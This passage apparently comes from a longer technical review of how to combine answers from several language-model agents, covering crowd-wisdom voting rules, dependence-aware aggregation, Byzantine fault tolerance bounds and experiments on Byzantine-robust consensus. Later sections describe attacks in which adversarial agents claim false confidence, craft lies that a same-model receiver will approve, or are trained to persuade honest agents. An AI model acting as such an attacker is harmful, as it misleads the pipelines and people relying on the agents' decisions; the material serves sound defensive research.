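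A receiving agent can compare the votes an answer gets with the votes it was expected to get, instead of grouping agents. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed this method for human crowds in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted.

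Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly answer yes, because they know it as a large historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer no but expect to be in the minority. Suppose two thirds of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95 percent would if it were. Suppose also that people know these rates and start with odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. By Bayes' rule, those who answer yes predict that 86 percent of people will answer yes, and those who answer no predict that 71 percent will. The average prediction is 81 percent. Only 67 percent answer yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

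Prelec and colleagues also construct a question about Columbia, South Carolina, with the same split of votes and the same stated confidence, but "yes" is the correct answer. On average, people predict that only 42 percent will vote yes. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can answer both questions correctly, so a rule also needs the predictions to distinguish them.

On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. The art prices show the double counting it corrects. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional started from the same assumption that expensive art is rare, and the vote counted this assumption once per person.

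The rule works only if some people have the relevant evidence and people can predict one another's answers. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon points out that people who have no idea what others think may predict an even split, in which case the rule gives the same answer as majority vote.

Ai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their version doesn't ask for predictions. It uses a log of unlabelled questions to estimate how often agent $i$ gives an answer when agent $j$ gives a certain answer. They prove that, if errors are conditionally independent, the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority vote does. They therefore reverse it. Inverse Surprising Popularity works out how many votes an answer would be expected to get if the other agents had answered differently. For $N$ agents with answers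 $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and $K$ options, it chooses the answer $s$ with the highest score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=s]\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\ne a_j}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a).$$

The first sum counts the votes for $s$, and the second is the expected number.

In their example, two agents are always right on yes-or-no questions and two toss coins. When both coin-tossers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. In the log, the two accurate agents always agree. Given the four agents' answers, the surprisingly popular rule predicts 2.33 votes for the right answer. The right answer gets only 2, so the rule rejects it. The inverse rule predicts 1.67 votes, so it accepts the right answer. Over all questions, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75 percent of the time, majority vote is right 87.5 percent of the time, and the inverse rule is always right.

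The inverse rule thus favours agents that habitually agree. This is sensible when they agree because they are accurate, but it also favours copies. In the earlier pool, agents 2 and 3 are copies that are right 70 percent of the time, and agent 1 is right 90 percent of the time. When the copies disagree with agent 1, their answer has two of the three votes, half a vote more than an even split. The inverse rule sets the expected count for that answer at only one vote, which doubles its lead to a full vote. The original rule sets the expected count at exactly two, so the result is a tie.

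Ai and colleagues tested the inverse rule on its own and as a source of reliability estimates, treating its answers as an answer key and then taking a weighted vote. With four strong models from different families, the gains were modest:

| Test set | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weighted vote using its estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (better of two responses) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
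| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Across 48 combinations of models and test sets, the inverse rule beat majority vote 96 percent of the time. It also did better in pools of two models from each of two families.

It did worse in Berti-Equille's test. On the 160 MMLU questions it was right 63.9 percent of the time, not significantly better than majority vote. On TruthfulQA its accuracy was 52.6 percent, significantly below majority vote's 65.0. The makeup of the agent pools may explain much of the difference. In the same-family pools that Ai and colleagues tested, no family outnumbered the other, whereas six of Berti-Equille's 13 agents ran on one weak model. Berti-Equille also had at most 160 questions per benchmark to estimate how agents' answers correlate, while Ai and colleagues had more than 11,000 per test set.

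### Modelling the dependence itself

A group label shows that two agents are related but not what makes them err together. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate a response's quality from features that mislead many judges at once, such as its length. They analyze how the scores of 11 to 20 models vary together, and split this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them. They then weight each judge by how closely its scores follow the factor that represents quality.

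The difficulty is identifying that factor. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, but in a pool dominated by one weak model, the strongest might well be that model's bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

CARE had the lowest error on all six sets of numerical ratings. The headline reduction of 26.8 percent is relative to majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numbers. Relative to a simple average, the reduction on the same data was 9 percent. On six sets of yes-or-no labels or preferences, a more elaborate version of CARE beat majority vote each time, but the simpler version did worse than majority vote on three. Berti-Equille ran the simpler version and found no significant difference from majority vote on any benchmark. Its calculation failed when agents gave identical answers, until Berti-Equille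 added a small correction, and it may not suit multiple-choice questions.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets align. Each judge has its own tendency to answer yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to answer yes together. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ depending on the true answer, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence, and the best rule must account for pairs of votes.

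In their three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote alike. On one question, judge 1 votes no while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. If the judges are treated as independent, the probability that the answer is yes comes out at 96.8 percent, but the correct figure is 3.8 percent. Both calculations use the right error rates for each judge, but only the correct one accounts for how rarely judges 1 and 3 split, and they are especially unlikely to split this way when the answer is yes. The example is extreme because judges 1 and 3 are both wrong more often than right.

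With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the model that allows couplings to differ improved on majority vote in all three tests:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

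These judges were more capable than the agents in Berti-Equille's pool, so modelling dependence can help with larger models too. But the method needs a long log, because it estimates a coupling between each pair of judges for each possible true answer. Six judges form 15 pairs, and 13 form 78. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled examples per task. Their method also covers only yes-or-no questions. Berti-Equille tried an approximation of it on MMLU's four-option questions and got 62.0 percent, about the same as majority vote.

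Kohli's results are another reason for caution. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, weights based on the measured correlations between the nine models closed a fifth of the gap between majority vote and what would be possible if the models' errors were independent. The weights did worse than majority vote when the task was to choose the likelier explanation.

### What twenty labels can do

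Berti-Equille also compared BP-TD with a much simpler method, which is to label a few questions and use only the agent that gets the most right. With 20 labelled questions, this beat every method of combining answers on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the chosen agent was right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for one vote per base model, and five labelled questions were enough to beat that voting method. On SciQ, where nearly every agent was right, the choice of method hardly mattered.

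So few labels were enough because they only had to identify the right base model. On those three benchmarks, each of the four Qwen agents was more accurate than any method of combining the answers. In a pool of evenly matched agents, a choice based on 20 labels would be largely luck, and choosing the best agent would help less. For example, the best of Kohli's nine models was no more accurate than their majority vote on the main test.

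Other ways of using the labels helped much less. Fixing up to 20 percent of the MMLU answers at their correct values changed BP-TD's accuracy on the rest by at most 0.1 points. Using ten labels to choose the threshold for raw agreement gave 66.9 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a threshold set automatically without labels. Choosing the threshold with labels beat the automatic method only with about 40 or more labels.

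In the contract pool, suppose B, C and D are copies and the operator doesn't know any agent's reliability. Majority vote follows the copies and is right 70 percent of the time. Giving each base model one vote produces a tie whenever A disagrees with the copies, and breaking ties at random makes the vote right 77.5 percent of the time overall. With 20 labelled contracts, the operator would identify A as the best agent about 85 percent of the time, and following whichever agent scored highest would be right about 83 percent of the time.

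## What Byzantine fault tolerance promises

Twenty labelled contracts may show which agent has been the most reliable, but not whether an attacker will control that agent tomorrow. Researchers who study Byzantine fault tolerance look for guarantees that hold whatever the Byzantine agents send. These guarantees assume only that at most $f$ of the $n$ agents are Byzantine. Nobody has to know which ones they are, and the agents' errors don't have to be independent.

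The problem comes from computer engineering. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied processors that must settle on the same values even though a faulty one may send conflicting information to the others. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold it as a story in which several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors.

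### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

Suppose A tells B and C whether the contract allows termination without cause. If it does, B will send the supplier a termination notice and C will hire a replacement. B and C must therefore use the same answer, and if A is honest, it must be A's answer. Any one of the three may be Byzantine, so B and C tell each other what A said.

If A is honest and says "yes" to both B and C, but C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "no," B must accept "yes," because an honest A reported it. Now suppose A is Byzantine and says "yes" to B and "no" to C, and C truthfully tells B that A said "no." B has received the same messages as before, so it must again accept "yes." But C has heard "no" from A and "yes" from B, so by the same argument it must accept "no," and B cancels the contract while C hires nobody.

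More discussion can't solve this, since Pease and colleagues prove that no algorithm works for three agents even with unlimited rounds of messages. In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

A fourth agent, D, makes agreement possible. A sends its answer to B, C and D, which tell each other what they heard and take the majority of the three versions. If A is honest and D is Byzantine, B and C each have at least two copies of A's true answer. If A is Byzantine and sends "yes" to B and C but "no" to D, the other three honestly exchange these answers. Each then has two yeses and one no, so they all accept "yes."

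In general, agreement requires

$$n\ge 3f+1,$$

or seven agents for two traitors and ten for three. The three-agent argument also explains the general bound. If some algorithm let $3f$ agents tolerate $f$ traitors, three agents could each simulate a third of them. One traitor among the three would control only $f$ simulated agents, so the three could reach agreement, which is impossible.

The original algorithm needs many messages because agents must also check what others claim to have heard. A's report alone takes 9 messages with four agents and 156 with seven. Later algorithms need far fewer.

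### Signatures and a trusted collector

Digital signatures remove the ambiguity that prevents three agents from reaching agreement when one is Byzantine. A signs its answers with a signature that nobody else can forge, and B and C forward the signed originals to each other. If A has signed both a "yes" and a "no," B and C can both see that A is Byzantine and fall back on the same default answer.

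With signatures, the honest agents can agree on what A said, however many of the others are Byzantine. But if they then take a majority vote on everyone's reports, the honest agents must outnumber the Byzantine ones, so tolerating $f$ Byzantine agents requires at least $2f+1$ agents in total.

A trusted collector also reduces the requirement to $2f+1$. If one program receives a single report from each agent and makes the decision, no agent can split the group by telling different members different things. Most of the pipelines in earlier sections have one receiving agent, so the $3f+1$ bound doesn't apply to them directly. However, the collector must be trustworthy, because adding agents can't protect against a collector that ignores their reports.

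The lower figure also assumes that the collector can wait for every report. An agent that uses tools may take a few seconds or an hour, and the collector can't tell a slow agent from a silent one. If it moves on after $n-f$ reports, the missing agents may all be honest, and $f$ of the reports it has may be Byzantine. It then needs $3f+1$ agents to be sure of an honest majority. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for groups without a collector. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time and $n\le 3f$, the group can meet only trivial requirements, meaning those that some fixed answer would satisfy whatever the agents propose.

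### Agreement, validity and truth

Researchers usually define the problem by three properties:

- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides.
- Agreement: no two honest agents decide on different answers.
- Validity: the decision depends in some specified way on what the honest agents proposed.

Without validity, a protocol that always answered "no" would succeed. The standard version, strong validity, requires that if all honest agents propose the same answer, the group can decide only on that answer. Weak validity requires this only when every agent is honest, so it no longer applies if even one agent is Byzantine.

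None of these properties requires the answer to be true. Suppose B, C and D are honest but have all missed the termination clause, while A is Byzantine. B, C and D propose "no," so under strong validity they must decide "no," even if A happens to send the correct answer. The group has then reached agreement as the theorem guarantees, but all the honest agents act on the same mistake.

Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values and that their solution guarantees only that all processors use the same value. They also argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." That may be reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but whether the contract allows termination has a correct answer. If honest agents split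 evenly on that question, one traitor can tip the vote towards the wrong answer.

A property that Civit and colleagues call external validity comes closer to requiring truth. It requires the decision to pass a fixed test, such as a blockchain's rule against spending the same money twice. In the contract example, a program could require every "yes" to quote a clause from the current agreement. This would rule out invented clauses but not misreadings of real ones.

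### Combining numbers

Suppose five agents estimate the cost of ending the contract, in thousands of dollars, as 10, 11, 12, 12 and 1000. The mean is 209, far from any of the five estimates. The median, or middle value, is 12. Another option is a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of reports an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far.

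| Rule | Result | Breakdown point with five reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 209 | 1 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 11.7 | 2 of 5 |
| Median | 12 | 3 of 5 |

Trimming has a simple guarantee, which Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, prove in a more general form. If at most $f$ of $n\ge 2f+1$ reports are Byzantine, removing the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest leaves only values inside the honest range, between the lowest and highest honest reports:

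1. At least one report remains, because $n-2f\ge 1$.
2. Suppose a remaining report is above the highest honest one. The $f$ reports removed from the top are at least as high, which makes $f+1$ reports above every honest one.
3. All of those reports must be Byzantine, but there are at most $f$ Byzantine reports, so this is impossible.
4. The same argument applies at the bottom. The average of the remaining reports therefore also lies inside the honest range.

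The proof doesn't involve independence, probability or the true cost. If all the honest agents overlook a $30,000 penalty, the trimmed mean leaves it out too. Colluders can also push the result towards one end of the honest range while keeping it within that range.

A result inside the range of honest reports is most useful when those reports are close together and any value between them would do. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of sensors measuring the same environment. If, however, some honest agents read a contract with a notice period of 30 days and others read an amendment that changed it to 90, an average of 60 is inside the range but appears in neither document.

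In distributed machine learning, each worker proposes many small adjustments to a model at once, so the rule must handle long lists of numbers. A rule called Krum scores each worker's list by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then selects the whole list with the lowest score. Applied to the five cost estimates with $f=1$, Krum gives 10 a score of 5, 11 a score of 2, each 12 a score of 1, and 1000 a score of almost two million, so it selects 12.

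Krum's guarantee assumes that honest workers' lists scatter independently around the right one, and copies violate this assumption. If three of the five agents were copies that all reported the same wrong cost, each would be at distance zero from the other two, and Krum would choose their answer.

### When agents hear only their neighbours

In some systems no program sees every report, and the agents have to bring their own estimates together. In the method of Dolev and colleagues, every agent sends its estimate to all the others, discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest estimates it receives, and averages a selection of the rest. With at least $3f+1$ agents, each round at least halves the spread of the honest estimates. A spread of $64,000 therefore shrinks to at most $1,000 in six rounds.

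With only $2f+1$ agents, the estimates stay inside the honest range but may never converge. Suppose B holds 10, C holds 12, and a Byzantine A sends 10 to B and 12 to C. B has 10, 10 and 12 and keeps the middle value, 10. C has 10, 12 and 12 and keeps 12. A can keep them from agreeing indefinitely by sending the same values again each time.

LeBlanc and colleagues adapt the method to networks in which each agent hears only from its neighbours. An agent discards up to $f$ values above its own and up to $f$ below it, then averages the rest with its own. No agent needs to know the shape of the whole network, but that shape determines whether the method works.

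In one of their examples, eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other, and the filter allows for two Byzantine agents. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 12, every agent discards the two outside values as suspicious. No agent ever changes its estimate, even though all eight are honest. The network looks well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing at least five agents.

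To rule out such cases, the researchers define a property called $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. If $r$ is $f+1$, that agent can't discard all the outside values, so the two groups can't ignore each other forever.

A Byzantine agent could occupy that linking position and refuse to change its value. The full theorem therefore requires either that every agent in one of the groups has $f+1$ outside neighbours, or that at least $f+1$ agents across the two groups do. With at most $f$ Byzantine agents, at least one of the linking agents is then honest. The theorem covers Byzantine agents that must send the same value to all their neighbours. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* later checked the result by computer and found several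 gaps in the proof.

### Whether language-model agents meet the premises

Using these results to choose a correct answer requires that receiving agents know who sent each message, that at most $f$ agents are Byzantine, that a program can compare the outputs, and that honest agents are right.

Pipelines can come closest to meeting the premise about identity, because the software that delivers messages can record the sender. But a valid signature doesn't show that D is free of prompt injection. Signatures also cover only exact text, so if C summarises A's report for B, C has to forward the original for B to check A's signature. Neither sender records nor signatures prevent one attacker from registering many agents under different names.

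The limit on $f$ is much harder to justify. Suppose seven agents are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, independently, and the operator counts a wrong answer as a fault. A trusted collector can tolerate three faults among seven agents, but more than three agents will be wrong on 3.3 percent of questions. Without a collector, the group can tolerate two faults, and more than two agents will be wrong on 14.8 percent. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to those questions. If the agents always err together, all seven are wrong on 20 percent of questions, so when agents share a base model, $f$ may have to equal the total number of agents.

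An operator can set $f$ higher than the number of Byzantine agents they expect, as a safety margin. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that a trimming filter still produced agreement when it allowed for more Byzantine agents than there were. But a higher $f$ requires more agents, and extra agents that run on the same model may fail when the others do.

A program can easily compare yes-or-no answers, dates and amounts, but it can't sort paragraphs from lowest to highest. Lee and colleagues have each agent score its neighbours' answers with its own model and discard up to $f$ of those that score below its own answer. They prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A persuasive wrong answer can still score well, so this guarantee limits the damage from unreliable agents only as far as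 the scores track correctness.

Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting among replicated computers relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. Language-model agents also break this assumption because they can answer differently even with identical prompts, so agreeing on the input doesn't guarantee agreement on the answer.

The premise that fails most often is that honest agents are right. In this theory, "honest" means only that an agent follows the protocol, and such an agent can still misread the contract. If the operator treats it as honest, strong validity may protect its mistake. If the operator treats it as faulty, it counts toward $f$. Lee and colleagues treat agents that make such mistakes as faulty. In their tests with seven agents, they set $f$ to three to cover one adversary and two weak but honest models, whereas the classical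 bound would require ten agents for exact agreement without signatures. On the mathematics problems that all 67 of Chen's models missed, every agent would count as faulty, and no value of $f$ below $n$ would be enough.

Language-model agents may not follow the protocol. Both *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) and Anand and Pappas found that agents often fail to agree on a number when a prompt merely asks them to. The theorems describe what a correct algorithm can do, so a program should exchange and count the agents' votes.

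### Treating model errors as crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes an easier standard. Its system, from the company Lyzr, splits a task into small actions and has several agents perform each one. A program groups similar answers, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. The researchers argue that model errors are not malicious, so the system can treat them as crashes and needs only $2f+1$ agents.

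The analogy with a crash is wrong because a crashed computer sends nothing, while a mistaken agent votes for the wrong answer. But $2f+1$ agents can still be enough if a trusted program collects the votes. If $f$ of them are wrong, the $f+1$ correct agents outvote them, even if the wrong ones coordinate. The system therefore tolerates deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, provided no more than $f$ agents are wrong at once. How often that condition holds depends on whether the agents err together.

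Patel and colleagues assume that agents' errors are independent. If each agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority of five is wrong on 0.12 percent of actions. With 13 agents, the binomial formula gives about one error per million actions, which is below the paper's target of 3.4. Patel and colleagues present 3.4 errors per million as a result from three business applications, but they state in an appendix that the figures follow from this formula, so the figures are not evidence that the agents' errors were independent.

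The paper does consider correlation, using a simple model in which all agents share one outcome with probability $\rho$ and otherwise err independently:

$$P(\text{majority wrong})=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}}+\rho\,p.$$

Here $p$ is one agent's error rate and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the majority's error rate under independence. For agents from different model families, the paper reports a correlation of 0.08. With $p$ at 5 percent, the formula gives an error rate of 0.4 percent, or about 4,000 per million. Adding agents can't reduce the error rate further, because the term $\rho p$ doesn't depend on the number of agents. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. That figure comes from an algebra mistake. Solving the equation correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

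Another assumption is that when two agents are both wrong, they seldom choose the same wrong answer. For a question with $K$ possible answers, the paper assumes that the probability of a match is at most $1/(K-1)$. On a yes-or-no question that limit is 1, so the assumption excludes nothing. On a four-option question it is one third, whereas pairs of models that Kim and colleagues compared chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

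The system's votes also fit the independence assumption poorly. The system called in more agents because of disagreement on about 11 percent of actions. Five independent agents with a 5 percent error rate would split three to two on only 2.3 percent of actions. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the program may have treated equivalent answers as different. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share, and say it failed when a task was ambiguous or required knowledge none of them had.

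Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391. At that level, the same formula gives an error rate of 2.0 percent, so using 13 agents instead of one would cut errors by little more than half. The all-or-nothing model is crude, and small, well-defined actions may produce less correlation than Kohli's language tasks. An operator who relies on $2f+1$ agents should therefore run them all on the same labelled actions and count how often more than $f$ are wrong.

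## Tests of Byzantine-robust methods on language-model agents

The guarantees of Byzantine fault tolerance depend on honest agents following a correct algorithm. Several research groups have tested what happens when language models replace part or all of that algorithm. Some measured whether the agents agreed on an answer, and others measured whether the answer was right.

### Agreeing on a number

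*Can AI Agents Agree?* describes a game in which each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reaches valid consensus if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end and at least one of them started with it.

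With no Byzantine agents, groups reached valid consensus in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. In most failed runs, time ran out before the agents agreed. Qwen3 14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and Qwen3 8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Qwen3 14B succeeded 75.4 percent of the time when told in the prompt that everyone was honest, but 59.1 percent when warned that some agents might not be.

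A simple program would succeed at this task every time. If each agent announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest one announced, they would all agree after one exchange. The failures therefore come from how prompted models behave.

Adding even one Byzantine agent to eight honest ones made valid consensus much rarer. The Byzantine agents mostly prevented agreement and seldom steered the group to an invalid number. They had to send everyone the same message, so they could not use the conflicting messages that prevent three agents from reaching agreement in the classical proof.

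Anand and Pappas added a classical filter to a similar game. Fifteen honest agents played against Byzantine agents instructed to push the numbers towards 0 or 50. Before an honest agent chose its next number, a program removed the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest numbers the agent had received. The agent then saw the rest and chose freely. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in about 100 percent of runs. Without it, they agreed in 10 percent of runs against two Byzantine agents in one comparison, and they never agreed against six, even after 30 rounds.

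The filter kept working when there were too many Byzantine agents for the classical guarantee to apply. Anand and Pappas explain that beyond the classical limit, some adversary could prevent agreement, but not every adversary will. Their adversary named extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove, and was not told about the filter. An adversary that named numbers inside the honest range might evade it.

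Part of the benefit may be unrelated to adversaries. In a test with fifteen honest agents and no Byzantine ones, removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent. That left each agent with only two or three numbers to consider, which probably made it easier to settle on one.

### What agreement shows about truth

Neither game has a right answer, so the success rates measure coordination, not accuracy. Anand and Pappas set an even weaker requirement than the first experiment, because the agreed number need not be one that any honest agent started with. Coordination still matters when several agents in a pipeline must act on one decision, such as ending a contract and hiring a replacement supplier.

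But a filter that produces agreement can also remove a correct estimate. Suppose five honest agents estimate the cost of ending the contract, in thousands of dollars, as 10, 11, 12, 12 and 42. Only the last agent noticed a $30,000 penalty. A filter that removes the highest and lowest estimates discards the 42, just as it would if an attacker had sent it, and the other agents soon agree on about 12.

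### Weighting by the sender's confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use confidence to tell good reports from bad ones. In one version of their method, CP-WBFT, each agent states its own confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the agent's answer is correct. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has higher confidence than its own. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

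Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were Byzantine. The classifier version selected the right answer to every question in all seven network arrangements. The version with stated confidence selected the right answer to 90 to 100 percent of mathematics questions, but only 20 to 40 percent of questions about whether a request was safe to answer. The researchers present their results as exceeding the classical limit, under which fewer than a third of the agents can be Byzantine.

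The comparison is misleading because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, not hostile ones. They tried to answer correctly and gave their real confidence. In one pairing, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker model and GPT-4o mini the stronger. In one mathematics test, the seven agents averaged 70 percent correct before exchanging answers, so the six "Byzantine" agents must have averaged at least 65 percent. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The results show that confidence can be used to identify a better model in a group of honest ones, at least on questions that suit the better model.

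A single lying agent can defeat the version that uses stated confidence. If six agents give the right answer with confidence 0.95 and one gives a wrong answer with confidence 1, the six adopt the wrong answer. Even if they kept their own answer, the wrong one would still win because its average confidence is higher. The classifier version resists this attack if the operator runs every model and reads the activations itself, but the operator can't do that when an agent belongs to another company.

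### Scoring by the receiving agent

Lee and colleagues tested this attack and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores what senders say about their own confidence. Each agent first answers alone and scores its own answer. It then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It solves the problem again, compares each neighbour's answer with its own reasoning, and scores that answer from 0 to 1.
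3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to $f$ of the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers and their scores, then keeps its own answer or changes it.

Seven agents going through six rounds need 91 model calls for each question.

In the main tests, four strong agents and two weak ones faced one adversary that claimed full confidence. The mathematics test used 100 competition problems. Its strong agents ran on GPT-4o mini and its weak ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The commonsense test used 30 questions, with GPT-5 and GPT-4o. When every agent could hear every other, accuracy changed as follows:

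| Agents | With CP-WBFT | With Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| Mathematics, weak | 23% to 49% | 26% to 34% |
| Commonsense, strong | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| Commonsense, weak | 72% to 17% | 77% to 80% |

Self-Anchored Consensus prevented the collapse but did little to make the strong agents more accurate on the commonsense test. It did better on 500 mathematics problems with small Qwen models, where the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68 to 72 percent. The commonsense result also depended on when the discussion stopped. The strong agents' accuracy fell to 66.7 percent after one round and was 70.0 percent after five, then recovered in the sixth.

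The tables do not include a plain vote on the agents' first answers, which would show whether communication helped, but one test allows that comparison. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The four were right on every problem before any exchange, so a majority vote among all seven first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right on 93.3 percent of problems, compared with 10 percent under CP-WBFT. The scoring limited the damage from communication, but a vote without communication would have been more accurate in this test.

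Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer that scores highest. It selected the right answer to 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal.

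Jo and Park only simulated those two systems, however, by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list. The evaluators included models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, while the workers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the evaluators might have done as well by answering the questions themselves.

The attacks were crude. Byzantine workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and Byzantine evaluators gave those answers full marks. In the example that Jo and Park examine, the system chose a right answer with eight honest evaluators and up to six Byzantine ones. It failed with seven Byzantine ones, although honest evaluators were still a majority. It also ranked one wrong answer above two right ones with only one Byzantine evaluator.

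### When the receiver shares the liar's blind spot

Lee and colleagues used an adversary that was easy to catch, because it replayed a weak model's answer to a different question. An agent has much more trouble catching a lie when it would have made the same mistake itself.

Suppose B, the receiving agent, and D, an attacker, run on the same base model. That model tends to overlook clauses in a contract's appendix, which is where the termination clause is. A correctly answers "yes," and D answers "no." B solves the problem itself and also misses the clause, so it scores its own answer and D's at 0.9 and A's at 0.2. The filter then discards A's answer and keeps D's.

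The guarantee Lee and colleagues prove does not prevent this, because it lets B keep any answer that scores at least as high as A's. They acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

An operator can measure the value of B's approval the same way as the value of a repeated report. If B accepts 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a report is true by 4.5. If B also accepts 90 percent of the false reports that its own base model finds convincing, the factor for those reports is 1, so its approval adds no evidence. An attacker with the same model can try many lies in private and send only those that pass. A test on ordinary mistakes would therefore overstate how well B's scoring protects against such an attacker.

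None of the tests described here measured this exact case, but there is related evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models routinely miss. *Pramana* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured the outputs of related models.

An attacker may not need the same base model as the honest agents if it can learn how they respond. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider against a model that imitated the honest agents. The insider cut debate accuracy from 69 to 25 percent and still worked against existing Byzantine defences. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed the effect.

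Using a different base model for the receiving agent should help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking other agents' work, and found an average overlap of 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. This low overlap is encouraging, but it could be higher for lies chosen to deceive a particular receiver. Running the same model twice can also catch some mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by one model had 52.2 percent of their findings in common, so nearly half appeared in only one review. But a second run can't catch an error that the model always misses.

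Evidence from outside the model may help more. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer once it could see the three passages the answer was based on. If A sends B the text of the termination clause, B no longer has to find a passage that its base model tends to overlook.

### Explanations in free text

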